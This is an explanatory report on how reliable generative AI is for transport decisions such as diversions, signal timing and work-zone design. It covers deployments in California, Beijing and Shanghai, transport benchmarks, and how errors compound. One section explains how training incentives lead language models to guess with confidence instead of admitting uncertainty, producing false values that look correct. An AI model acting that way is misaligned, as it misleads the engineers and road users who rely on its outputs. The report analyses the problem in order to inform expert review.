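# Reliability of generative AI in safety-critical transport decisions: where experts still need to check its work

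## What does generative AI do in transport, and when does a decision become safety-critical?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or plans. Earlier kinds of AI classify, predict or optimise, such as by counting cars in a camera image or forecasting the queue at a junction ten minutes ahead. The best-known generative systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from huge collections of text, and often images, and use them to build an answer piece by piece. Transport agencies and researchers have tried them on crash reports, traffic databases, signal timings, detours and work-zone plans. Most of the published work is still experimental. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 127 reports on road and transit operations and found 97 offline or simulation tests, one limited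 live pilot and no documented case of sustained routine use.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces them one at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart. The model processes everything in front of it (the user's request, any attached documents, the part of the answer that already exists) and gives a raw score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

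p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. A separate routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal's toy example has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. A decoder that always takes the top candidate will pick the first token every time, while one that draws at random in those proportions will pick a different token about one time in three. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top candidate's share to 87 percent, and raising it to 2 reduces the share to 45 percent. *Large Language Models* (Gao, Movaghar and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for transport readers, compares always taking the top candidate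 to tapping the first suggestion in a phone's autocomplete. This method often produces poor text, so developers commonly use random draws.

No step in this loop checks whether a token is true. When writing a timing plan, the model selects between "nineteen" and "ninety" based only on their scores. Current models can write out their working at length before they answer, search documents and use a calculator. These steps remove errors, but the same loop still generates the text that reaches the user.

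### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The random draw is the obvious reason a model's answers vary, but they can vary even when it is switched off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with the temperature set to zero to remove the random draw. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

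The cause was the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. The server groups many users' requests into batches, and that order changes with the size of the batch. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. When the researchers fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate timing test, their improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally takes 26.

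Answers can also vary for reasons other than arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling anyone. Live data changes too, so an agency that repeats a question about a road closure may be submitting a different input. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. Repeatability also has limits as a goal, since a system with no sources of variation will repeat its mistakes exactly, which helps investigators more than road users.

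### Why a false value looks like a true one

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement or value produced by a generative model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn patterns such as spelling, but facts such as birthdays are arbitrary, and the model cannot infer them if it has not seen them often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free training text leads to errors. The rate of false outputs is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. Kalai and colleagues also asked an open model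 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Transport engineers need many facts that are specific to one place or time, such as the headroom under a particular railway bridge or the date a particular lane reopens. A language model can't predict these from patterns in language, just as it can't predict a person's birthday.

The second stage refines the model. Most tests developers use to score models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model to do well on these tests favours guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings steer this stage often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. As a result,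 an invented clearance time has the same units, decimal point and confident tone as a correct one.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), however, cites work in which larger models estimated fairly well how likely they were to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so a model can contain a usable signal of doubt even when its answer shows none. The best recent models also decline to answer far more often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. This means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 4 percent and a partial answer or none to the rest. The next-best model's rate was 11 percent, and a third model had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. An agency's exposure to hallucinations therefore depends a good deal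 on which model it buys. The test's six subject areas do not include transport, and a general test cannot show how a model will perform on a particular city's roads.

Giving a model documents to work from helps, but the model can still cite a real source for details that the source doesn't support. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes tests of early-2026 models, since overtaken, on research questions. Web search cut one model's rate of faulty references from 38.6 to 7 percent, but in 29.5 percent of cases the source still did not support the details that the model attributed to it. An engineer who sees a real manual cited may therefore trust a requirement that isn't in it. Models can also apply rules in the wrong place. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity asked chatbots the same questions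 every day for ten weeks, and several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Lane-closure standards also differ between jurisdictions, so a model could make the same mistake with them.

### What the older tools do differently

Traffic engineers have used computers for decades. In *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025) list the main families of methods as statistical models, physics-based simulation and rule-based control. A signal controller may follow a fixed rule, such as giving the side road a green light when a detector registers a car. An optimiser searches for the signal timings that minimise total delay within limits an engineer has entered. A forecasting model estimates demand from past traffic counts.

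These tools go wrong fairly often, usually because the traffic counts are old or the calibration is poor, but their objectives and limits are written down explicitly. An optimiser constrained to a minimum green of seven seconds cannot return six unless the software has a bug, and if no plan meets all the constraints, a sound optimiser reports that. An LLM's parameters contain no explicit minimum green. Writing the minimum into the prompt makes a six-second green less likely but does not rule it out.

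The argument for using LLMs is that they can handle information that older tools miss. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* that a lane closure, a temporary access restriction or an event that draws pedestrians can change what an otherwise similar traffic count means. Such news tends to reach a control room as text, speech or pictures, which an LLM can process but an ordinary optimiser cannot. LLMs are weaker with maps, physics and numbers, where Karim and colleagues see a gap between language models and the data that transport relies on. Many designs therefore have the LLM interpret the situation, then call a simulator or a calculator for the figures. Sabir and colleagues favour this division and would leave forecasting, optimisation, hard constraints and low-level control to the specialist tools. This shifts some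 of the risk to the hand-over, because a simulator given the wrong junction layout will return precise results that don't apply to the real junction.

### Three decisions and the people who make them

Suppose a lorry overturns on a ring road at half past four. An operator in the traffic management centre, the control room where an agency monitors roads and changes signals and message signs, must decide where to send the traffic. An LLM can process the incident ticket and the response manual and propose a diversion. Li and colleagues say that before the proposal is used, someone should check that no critical facts are missing, that it follows procedure, that the resources exist, and that it has explicit approval. The operator may also know that the obvious parallel road passes a school, or that a crew started digging there this morning.

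When a supermarket opens beside a junction, a signal engineer revises the signal timing plan, the values that control the lights. These include green times and clearance intervals (the yellow, all-red or pedestrian time that lets people leave the junction before conflicting traffic starts). A model can propose all these values from traffic counts, but the counts will not show that lorries come downhill faster than the speed limit or that residents of a nearby care home need longer to cross.

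Design covers roads, bridges and the temporary layouts around roadworks. A routine job such as closing one lane of a dual carriageway for resurfacing requires a plan of signs, cones and speed limits. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) is a case study of using an LLM to help prepare such plans in Wisconsin. For a permanent road or bridge, the expert is a licensed civil or structural engineer, who may have walked the site, studied the soil borings and learned which details local contractors tend to build badly.

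An agency could type much of this knowledge into a prompt. Often, though, nobody has written it down, or it is stored in a system that isn't connected to the model. The model may well produce a plan that looks complete without it.

Researchers disagree about how closely experts then need to be involved. In *Generative AI in Transportation Planning*, Da, Chen and colleagues (2025) include emergency rerouting and infrastructure design among the uses, and envisage experts setting high-level goals and criteria while the system generates plans and does much of the validation. Yet they also warn that general-purpose LLMs do not inherently understand infrastructure constraints and that generative forecasts can miss local nuances. An expert who mainly sets goals is unlikely to catch such errors, for example a missing weight limit on one bridge. Sabir and colleagues want human approval, and a safety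 monitor independent of the model, wherever an error may have material consequences. Their position is stronger because so much local knowledge never reaches the model.

### What makes a decision safety-critical

Writers on transport AI tend to call whole tasks safety-critical. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), for instance, describes signal control as safety-critical and time-sensitive. Legislators have their own definitions. For deciding what an expert must check, it is more useful to assess each output separately by how severe the harm from an error would be, how long people have to notice the error, and whether they can undo it. An output is safety-critical when an error in it could kill or seriously injure someone and staff could not count on catching and reversing it first.

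| Output | Harm if it is wrong | Time to notice | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion after a crash | Usually delay; injury or death if it leads traffic into a hazard or blocks an ambulance | Minutes | They can change the signs, but cannot recall drivers who have already turned off |
| Green time at a junction | Usually a longer queue | Hours or days | Yes, by restoring the old value |
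| Clearance interval at the same junction | A collision or a struck pedestrian | Possibly one signal cycle | They can restore the value after a crash, which is too late |
| Work-zone layout | A vehicle among the workers, or a crash at the back of a queue | Days before the work starts, minutes afterwards | Yes, if someone sees the fault before a driver meets it |
| Strength of a bridge beam | Collapse | Months of review, then perhaps years out of sight | Cheaply on paper, at great cost once built |

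The two signal rows come from a single timing plan. An engineer with an hour to review a model's proposal would do well to spend most of it on the clearance intervals. The bridge beam could cause the worst harm but also allows the most time for review. That time protects people only if a qualified person uses it for expert validation, which means checking the output against evidence from outside the model before anyone uses it.

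### Four levels of authority

The damage from a wrong output, such as an all-red time of 0.2 seconds at a junction that needs two, also depends on what the system is allowed to do with it. A system can have one of four levels of authority: it may advise, draft, set the parameters of another controller, or control equipment directly.

If the model only advises, an engineer asks a question and gets a number. Nothing on the street changes until the engineer acts on it, and because the engineer was looking for that number, there is a fair chance they will notice that it is wrong. If the model drafts a full timing sheet, the incorrect 0.2 appears among dozens of sensible values. The engineer still has to approve the sheet, but can now miss the error by not checking that line.

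A model that sets parameters sends the value to a conventional controller, which uses it to run the lights. Unless the controller or another program rejects values below a fixed limit, drivers face the short all-red as soon as the new plan starts. A model with direct control has no timing sheet. It sets the start of each green from moment to moment, too fast for a person to review, so the remaining protection is whatever independent equipment the agency has installed, such as the conflict monitor in the signal cabinet.

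Sabir and colleagues use a similar scale, from no authority to act to repeated action within set limits. Their review covers 42 groups of studies, some on self-driving vehicles. Fourteen groups reached the top grade of capability, where a system acts, observes the result and changes its next decision, but 13 of them did so only in simulation.

Variation between runs also matters more when a model has the authority to act. Hydari and Iqbal show how one different token can lead to a different tool call, and then to a different action. If a model only gives advice, a change in wording from one day to the next is a nuisance at worst, but a model that controls traffic signals could give two identical queues different green times.

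## Which agencies already use it, and who checks the output?

California's highway department runs two generative systems across the state, and Shanghai's traffic police use an AI agent at more than 1,800 junctions. Li and colleagues' review nevertheless found no documented case of sustained routine use, perhaps because agencies describe these systems in award entries, press releases and newspaper interviews rather than research papers. Those sources are fair evidence of what a system does, but not of how well it works.

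The figures for the systems below come from the agencies that run them, the companies that supply them, or news reports that rely on those sources. No outside body has published an evaluation, and nobody has published a crash count that isolates the effect of the AI. None of these agencies has reported switching a system off, which could mean that the systems all work or that agencies don't publicize failures.

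### Which "AI signals" are generative?

Many products sold as AI for traffic contain no generative model, or none that anyone has described. The Seoul newspaper article *고양시 ‘실시간 AI 교통신호 시스템’ 정식 운영* (한, 2026) reports on one example, a signal system in Goyang, South Korea, that counts vehicles with cameras at seven junctions and adjusts the signals to match. In a month's trial, it changed signal times by 4 to 26 seconds. A miscount could give a road too little green time, but the system has no language model that could invent a road closure.

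Prediction tools are also common. According to Streetsblog USA's *Can This Tool Predict Where Your City's Next Car Crash Will Happen?* (2026), highway departments in New Mexico, Massachusetts, Ohio and Texas use StreetVision to help decide where to put roundabouts and speed cameras. It combines crash records with phone data on hard braking, speeding and distraction to estimate where crashes are likely. Texas also uses AI for incident detection and generative AI tools for staff, which GovTech's *TxDOT Transforms AI Strategy Into Agencywide Implementation* lists as separate deployments.

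An engineer can test a crash forecast against the crashes that follow, but has to check a generated report claim by claim. Many products combine forecasting with generative AI, so a buyer needs to ask which component chooses the value used on the road.

### California: answers and draft investigations

The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) has the best-documented systems. Most of the public detail comes from the California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), which presents both systems favorably because it is an entry for a national award.

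Traffic Mobility Insights, in production since August 2025, lets engineers query seven statewide data systems and nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents in plain English. The data systems cover subjects such as crashes, lane closures and weather. The platform's role is advisory, and each answer links to the data and policy behind it. It also forecasts bottlenecks, which does not need a generative model.

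Road Safety Insights, in production since November 2025, drafts safety investigation digests. Each digest brings together what the state knows about a place where pedestrians or cyclists face a high risk and suggests countermeasures. The aim, according to the State of California's *Vulnerable roadway users safety project*, is to find such places before crashes accumulate there. Software agents interpret each request, fetch data from more than 30 datasets and generate the findings. Caltrans engineers devised the safety scores used to set priorities, so the ranking does not depend on the language model alone.

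According to the technology department, staff review every output of both systems before it informs a decision. The department gives no figure for how long a review takes or how often reviewers find mistakes. The 95 percent accuracy it reports for Traffic Mobility Insights applies to detecting delay at individual measuring stations, not to the written answers.

The department measured the volume of digests produced with Road Safety Insights. In the first two weeks, nearly 60 engineers generated 560 drafts. A digest used to take 20 to 30 hours to compile, so the department estimates that the tool avoided 11,200 to 16,800 hours of work. But 60 engineers working full time for two weeks have only about 4,800 hours, so they could not have compiled most of those digests without the tool. The extra digests may well be good for safety, because engineers can examine more dangerous places, but each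 engineer also had about nine drafts to check in those two weeks.

An engineer can follow the draft's citations to check whether the standards support its claims. A cluster of crashes that the digest left out is much harder to spot, because nothing in the draft points to it and the engineer would have to go back to the original records.

Evacuation leaves the least time for review. The technology department says Traffic Mobility Insights generates evacuation routes during wildfires and earthquakes, accounting for bridge closures and live highway conditions. The tool answers most queries in under 45 seconds, but a person still has to confirm that the route is open. The department does not name any fire in which incident teams used one of these routes.

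Official accounts also differ on whether the system is still being tested. In October 2025, two months after the stated production date, Preston told the California Transportation Commission that Caltrans was still piloting it (*Innovations in Transportation*, 2025). The State of California's undated web page, *Traffic mobility insights project*, describes it as a test.

Caltrans has not reported any change in crashes, deaths or injuries from either system. It has proposed also using Road Safety Insights to evaluate how completed projects affect safety, but some of those projects would have been chosen with the platform's help.

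### Miovision: a language model in front of an optimiser

Miovision, a Canadian traffic technology company, launched an LLM-based assistant called Mateo in April 2026 (Miovision, 2026). Engineers ask it about their network, and it searches the city's data and returns charts, maps and summaries that cite the original records. The City of Coquitlam in British Columbia helped test it, and a city representative credits it with saving "countless hours".

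In May, Miovision (2026) made Mateo, a language model, the first stage of a product for retiming signals. Mateo searches live and past data for junctions and corridors that perform badly. A separate program then computes new timings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly scores many candidate plans and recombines and alters the best of them. An engineer reviews the plan and decides whether to send it to the signal controller through a third program.

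This is close to the division of labour that Sabir and colleagues favour. The LLM does not compute the timings, so a hallucinated number cannot directly affect those used on the street. The LLM would be more likely to contribute to a failure by leaving a junction off the list, and an engineer reviewing the plans for other junctions would have no reason to notice.

Miovision gives the engineer side-by-side comparisons of old and new plans, a version history and validation reports. It also advertises that agencies can review and deploy a plan "in only a few clicks", which saves time but also makes it easy to approve a plan without checking it carefully. The company does not say whether the software stops agencies from deploying a plan that nobody has opened.

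Miovision says that retiming takes up to 50 percent less time and that Mateo cuts the investigation of complaints and alerts by up to 95 percent. These are a seller's best-case figures, and the company has published no results on crashes or near misses. A safety benefit is still plausible. The company says agencies often retime a junction only every three to five years, at $3,000 to $5,000 per junction, so many signals run on plans made for traffic that has since changed.

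### Beijing: a large model at 13 junctions

In the Sidaokou area of Haidian, a district of Beijing, a large AI model adjusts the signals at 13 junctions. This is the city's first use of such a model for signal control, according to a local news report, 京报网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026). Cameras and other sensors supply data for a 3D replica of the traffic. The model analyses flows, queues and congestion, then generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, according to *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily). Green lights lengthen automatically by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic builds up. By June 2026 the system was live at 19 junctions across the district.

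It is unclear how much of this is generative. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, attributes the signal control to "proprietary algorithms" from the supplier, ZKBRAIN, so the large model may interpret the scene while a conventional optimiser calculates the timings. A driver could not tell the difference, since Goyang's system also changes signal times by several seconds based on camera counts.

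Whatever the mix, the system has the authority to at least set parameters. None of these reports mentions a person who approves the plans, and nobody could read four plans per second. Software presumably picks which plan to use, but the reports do not explain how it chooses or what fixed limits protect the time pedestrians need to cross.

According to the published results, average speed at the 13 junctions rose by about 21 percent and a congestion index fell by about 19 percent. The newspaper does not say who took the measurements or over what period. Average speed rises when cars stop less often, so it is a poor measure of how fast they pass a crossing or whether anyone gets hurt.

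No crash figures for the pilot junctions are public. The local report that announced the pilot also gives a 30 percent fall in the accident rate and a 22.7 percent fall in the violation rate, but those figures are for a junction at Changchun Street, in a different district. The authorities physically redesigned that junction by removing a contraflow lane, widening the cycle lane and improving the left-turn signals. The headline of *北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故* (2026), from the radio station 北京新闻广播, pairs the AI signals with zero deaths at key junctions in the first half of the year, but according to the text below it, that figure covers 100 key junctions across the whole city.

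Another district, Chaoyang, has put 62 junctions under a system of five software agents since June. One agent diagnoses congestion, one generates timing plans, one sends them to the signals, one evaluates the results and one coordinates the others. Average delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15 percent and stops along the main road by 25.2 percent, according to 北京日报's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). The newspaper does not say whether the agents use a generative model. City traffic authorities guide the project, but here too no named person approves each plan. A commentary the next day, 新京报's *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), pointed out that the system depends on sensors and network links, and that the police need a plan for manual control when these fail.

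### Shanghai: from 360 junctions to 1,800 in a year

Shanghai's deployment is far larger. Its traffic police began a pilot in March 2025 with a model they trained on more than 950,000 items of professional knowledge. The model was in use at 360 junctions in January 2026 (Shanghai Observer, *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle*, 2026) and at more than 1,800 by December (周, *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源 智能体治堵为“车多路少”开良方*, 2026). It identifies the cause of a queue and proposes a remedy, such as a new signal plan or a change to the lanes.

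At first, the model reported congestion when cars were only waiting for pedestrians. According to 杨 (2026), a reporter for a Shanghai evening paper, the police catalogued more than 6,000 typical kinds of hold-up at junctions and trained the model for five more rounds. Its alert accuracy rose from 84.4 to 96.7 percent, which still leaves about one alert in thirty wrong. Of these deployments, this is the clearest published example of experts finding a particular kind of error and measuring how much their fix helped.

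How much the model can do on its own depends on the type of fix. People decide on new lanes, because those need a road crew. Signal plans used to take one or two weeks and now go out in real time. Engineers can't have spent all of those weeks checking carefully, but the delay gave them a chance to notice mistakes. A police official quoted in 新华社's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) described the earlier model's output as fully automatic signal adjustments, which suggests that officers don't approve each one.

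People were more involved at Wujiaochang, a shopping and university district. Cars turning left at one junction met a red light at the next, filled the short road between the two and blocked the first junction. The agent traced the problem and recommended retiming the signals along the whole road, adding a wider cycle lane, and using a red light to hold back right-turning cars when many cyclists are waiting. The traffic police then settled the signal plan, which clears the queue at the second junction 12 seconds before the first one releases more cars.

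Evening-peak alerts for conflicts between motor vehicles and cyclists fell there from more than 300 a day to between 20 and 30. This is the closest any published result comes to a safety outcome. However, the system itself counts the alerts, and the authorities changed the lanes as well as the signals. Separating cyclists from turning cars would probably have reduced conflicts no matter who suggested it.

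The citywide speed figures are hard to interpret. Police gave the average gain at individual junctions as 12.9 percent in January, 4.1 percent in July and 11.9 percent in December, and the reports do not explain the July dip. The January figure came from a third party's navigation data, which is better than data from a system's own sensors, but the speeds behind it, 21.87 and 24.53 kilometres per hour, give a gain of 12.2 percent rather than 12.9. The police also started with important and congested junctions, and places picked at their worst tend to improve somewhat anyway. Without similar untreated junctions for comparison, nobody can say how much of the gain is due to the model.

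Shanghai has not published crash figures for the junctions that use it. Road deaths across the city fell by 7 percent in 2025, but the police attributed the drop to their enforcement campaigns.

### Language models in the control room

Drivers can also hear AI-generated errors on the radio. INRIX, an American traffic data company, sells radio networks a generative AI product that turns incident data into broadcast-ready bulletins (INRIX, 2026). The company calls it "fully automated" and advertises that it needs no manual scripting. INRIX says the incident data are validated before the model writes the bulletin, but that check cannot catch a wrong exit number that the model introduces.

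Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Texas, has connected a commercial LLM to a state transport department's traffic management software. Its engineers spent the year to October 2025 building an interface so that operators could use the software in ordinary language instead of learning its menus. The LLM receives a written description of each tool, chooses one and calls it. Some tools look up past incidents or help pages, and others act on the system, for example by displaying a camera feed.

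The institute says that the interface can collect live data and perform real actions. It does not name the state or say that operators use the interface on shift, and it has published no error rate or safety results. It doesn't say whether an operator must confirm an action before the software carries it out. Confirmation hardly matters for a camera feed, since an operator who sees the wrong picture can ask again. But if the department added a tool for changing message signs, a misunderstood request could show drivers a false instruction.

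## How well does it do on transport tasks when tested?

Agencies that run generative systems have published little about how often the output is wrong. Researchers measure error rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The best models answer nearly nine in ten multiple-choice transport questions correctly, but get only about half the marks on complete engineering jobs.

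Transport benchmarks for language models date back to at least 2024. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* cites one from that year, by Syed and colleagues, on accuracy and consistency in transportation system engineering. Developers have replaced their models several times since then, so the early scores are out of date.

### A multiple-choice exam

*TRIP-Evaluate* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 837 questions with four options each. They are grouped by the role of the person who would need the answer, with 281 on traffic management, 194 on planning and design, 191 on travellers' decisions and 171 on vehicles. Of these questions, 596 are plain text, 198 include an image, such as a junction layout, and 43 use point clouds, which are sets of 3D points recorded by laser scanners. The researchers converted each point cloud into two flat pictures, one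 from above and one from the front, because most models that accept images were trained on 2D ones.

Each wrong option contains one identifiable mistake, such as a missing condition. For example, stopping sight distance is the length of road a driver must be able to see to stop in time. At 80 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 128 metres. A model that leaves out the reaction time will get 73 metres, which looks reasonable. An engineer who relied on that figure could put a crossing too close to a bend.

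A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 88.8 percent, and most other models scored between 75 and 85 percent. Several more models passed 85 percent on the text questions alone. Including the images and point clouds lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. The point clouds lowered them most, with every model roughly 30 to 57 points less accurate on them than on text. Questions about planning and design were consistently harder than those about travellers' decisions.

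The models' scores differ much more on the 214 hard questions. These questions combine several formulas and conditions, so one unit error can make every later step wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 49.6 percent and Qwen-max 47.8 percent, about 45 and 42 points below their scores on medium questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which handle long reasoning better, fell by about 14 and 21 points. Gong and colleagues also noticed answers that looked like careful step-by-step working but skipped a unit check or an intermediate value.

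These scores include some lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4

so k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75. On that assumption, a score of 49.6 percent means knowing about a third of the answers, and 88.8 percent means knowing about 85 percent of them. Models do not really guess at random, but the correction gives a better idea of how they might do without four options to choose from. The options also help in another way, since a model whose result matches none of them can tell that it has made a mistake. An engineer's spreadsheet offers no such hint.

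Calculation was a weak point even in plain text. Gong and colleagues report 45.6 percent accuracy on numerical questions in that format, and 42.3 percent on the hard ones, but they do not name the models behind these figures. The figures are unlikely to describe the leader, Gemini 3 Flash, which made about 94 errors on the whole test. A model with 45.6 percent accuracy would make about 139 errors on the 255 calculation questions alone. The 45.6 percent is more likely an average that includes much weaker models, so an agency should not apply it to the model it plans to buy.

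Gong and colleagues ran each model once. With only 214 hard questions, chance alone could shift a score by about seven percentage points either way, so DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-max are effectively tied. The margin for the 43 point-cloud questions is about twice as wide. The test was meant to fit Chinese regulations and practice, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can apply the rules of other countries. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

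### Looking up rules in a manual

In *GEMS-RAG*, Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the American national standard for signs, signals and road markings. They wrote 150 questions and fixed the correct answers in advance. Their software searches the manual for relevant rules, tables and drawings, follows the cross-references between them, and gives the results to a model, which writes an answer with citations.

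All 12 models scored between 85 and 88 out of 100. The scores are close partly because a quarter of the points were for the search, which was almost the same for every model. By a stricter measure, which counts only answers that were completely correct, with nothing missing and the right citation, Claude Fable 5 got 80 percent of the questions right. It also had the highest overall score. The 150 questions included 30 that the manual cannot answer, and the model got full credit on 29 of those. It got full credit on 91 of the other 120, or 76 percent.

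Most of the lost points were for leaving out a definition, exception, quantity, threshold or citation, and few were for wrong conclusions. Omitting a rule is better than inventing one, but it can be just as dangerous. For example, a model could give the standard walking speed for timing a crossing but leave out the guidance to consider a lower speed where slower pedestrians regularly cross. An engineer who checked the manual would find the cited rule exactly as described, but residents of a nearby care home would still not have enough time to cross.

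The quality of the search made a surprisingly large difference to accuracy. When Azad and colleagues connected three models to more standard search methods, the share of fully correct answers was about 48 to 50 percentage points lower, even with the best of those methods. An agency that tests a model with one search tool and deploys it with another has therefore not tested the system it is using.

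The grading is a weakness of this study. Another language model, GPT-5.6, helped build the benchmark and also marked the answers. People reviewed only the cases where its confidence was 50 percent or lower. Licensed engineers might have penalized a missing exception more heavily.

### Does training on engineering manuals help?

An alternative to searching the manual is to train the model on it. In *Customized Generative AI Agent for Transportation Engineering Practice*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models on the same American manual and two federal policy papers on automated vehicles. They kept each model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, which can be done on a single graphics card.

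Training greatly improved three of the six models. On BLEU-4, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text by comparing runs of up to four words, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.9 to 58.1 percent, Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9 to 57.9 and Mistral-7B from 8.3 to 46.4. The other three gained less than five points each, so the same training method can work well on one model and barely help another.

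These numbers are poor evidence of engineering skill. If an answer gave a minimum green time of seventeen seconds where the reference has seven, its BLEU-4 score would drop very little, because nearly all the words would still match. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the trained models gave correct values or applied the rules to the right cases.

Public transport routes are easier to check. *TransitLM* (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, on route data from four cities. The model reproduced the reference route exactly in up to 71 percent of cases, and some of the routes that did not match may still have been usable. Six general-purpose models did badly on an easier version, in which they only had to name the stations where passengers get on and off. Training clearly helped, because the data contained the local facts the model needed.

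Training helped less in Wisconsin, where the task was to judge which traffic strategies a roadworks plan needed. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*, the trained models found a reasonable share of the needed strategies but tended to suggest too many, so an engineer has to work out which ones don't belong.

For rules that change, searching the current document is usually the safer choice. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the December 2023 edition of the manual, while Azad and colleagues searched a revised 2025 version. Updating a search tool means replacing a file and rebuilding the index, whereas a trained model must be retrained and may still reproduce some of the old wording.

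### Complete engineering jobs

Real work seldom consists of questions with short answers. *PLE*, by Google researchers Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), tests models on 85 jobs in civil, structural, electrical and mechanical engineering, with an average of 61 project files per job. Some of the files are out of date or irrelevant, as on a real project. In one job, the model has to check part of a cost estimate against the drainage drawings, correct the quantities and write a memo for an engineer to sign.

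The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, averaged 50.6 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for GPT 6 Astra and 43.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude scored 69.9 percent on the 18 civil engineering jobs, which included site layouts and drainage, and 46.6 percent on the ten structural ones.

Han and colleagues made the tasks hard on purpose, revising 41 of them until Claude Opus 5, an earlier top model, scored below a set limit. The results therefore probably understate how well these systems would do on ordinary work. Han and colleagues also give no score for human engineers, who might not get full marks either.

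Results also varied a good deal between attempts. Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on every job in each of seven software set-ups. The best and worst of the three scores differed by 15 points on average, and by at least 30 points in 105 of the 595 combinations of job and set-up. One successful demonstration is therefore weak grounds for buying a system.

The most useful result for safety comes from the 41 jobs with a stricter marking scheme, which requires most designs to meet a list of separate constraints. Some constraints are "hard", meaning that breaking one makes a design unsafe or unworkable. The leading system's designs met 91 percent of their constraints on average, but only 41.3 percent of the designs met every hard one. A reviewer who checked a few constraints at random would probably find no violations, even in an unsafe or unworkable design.

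Letting a model practise and check its own work helps somewhat. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimSkill*, had an AI agent set itself tasks in a traffic simulator for about 80 hours and save 150 procedures it had worked out. The agent's notes and procedures raised the success rate on two sets of 40 new tasks by up to 25 percentage points, though not for every model. The method relies on a simulation often being easier to check than to build. Software can confirm that a simulation runs and that the reported figures match its output, but these checks would not reveal, for example, that the simulated junction lacks a right-turn lane that the real one has.

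### How small error rates add up

Suppose a signal timing plan contains 40 values, the model derives each one independently, and each has a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that the whole plan is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

If a model gets each value in a plan right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, about a third of plans with 40 values will contain at least one error. An accuracy of 99 percent is realistic for a narrow task. In *LIDSA* (2026), the top four models were right on 98.8 to 99.8 percent of single decisions at simulated junctions. At those rates, 8 to 38 percent of 40-value plans would contain an error. To keep the share of faulty plans below 1 percent, a model would have to get each value right about 99.975 percent of the time.

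Many of these errors would only lengthen a queue. If eight of the 40 values are clearance intervals, about 8 percent of plans would have a wrong clearance interval, and some of those would be wrong in the safe direction.

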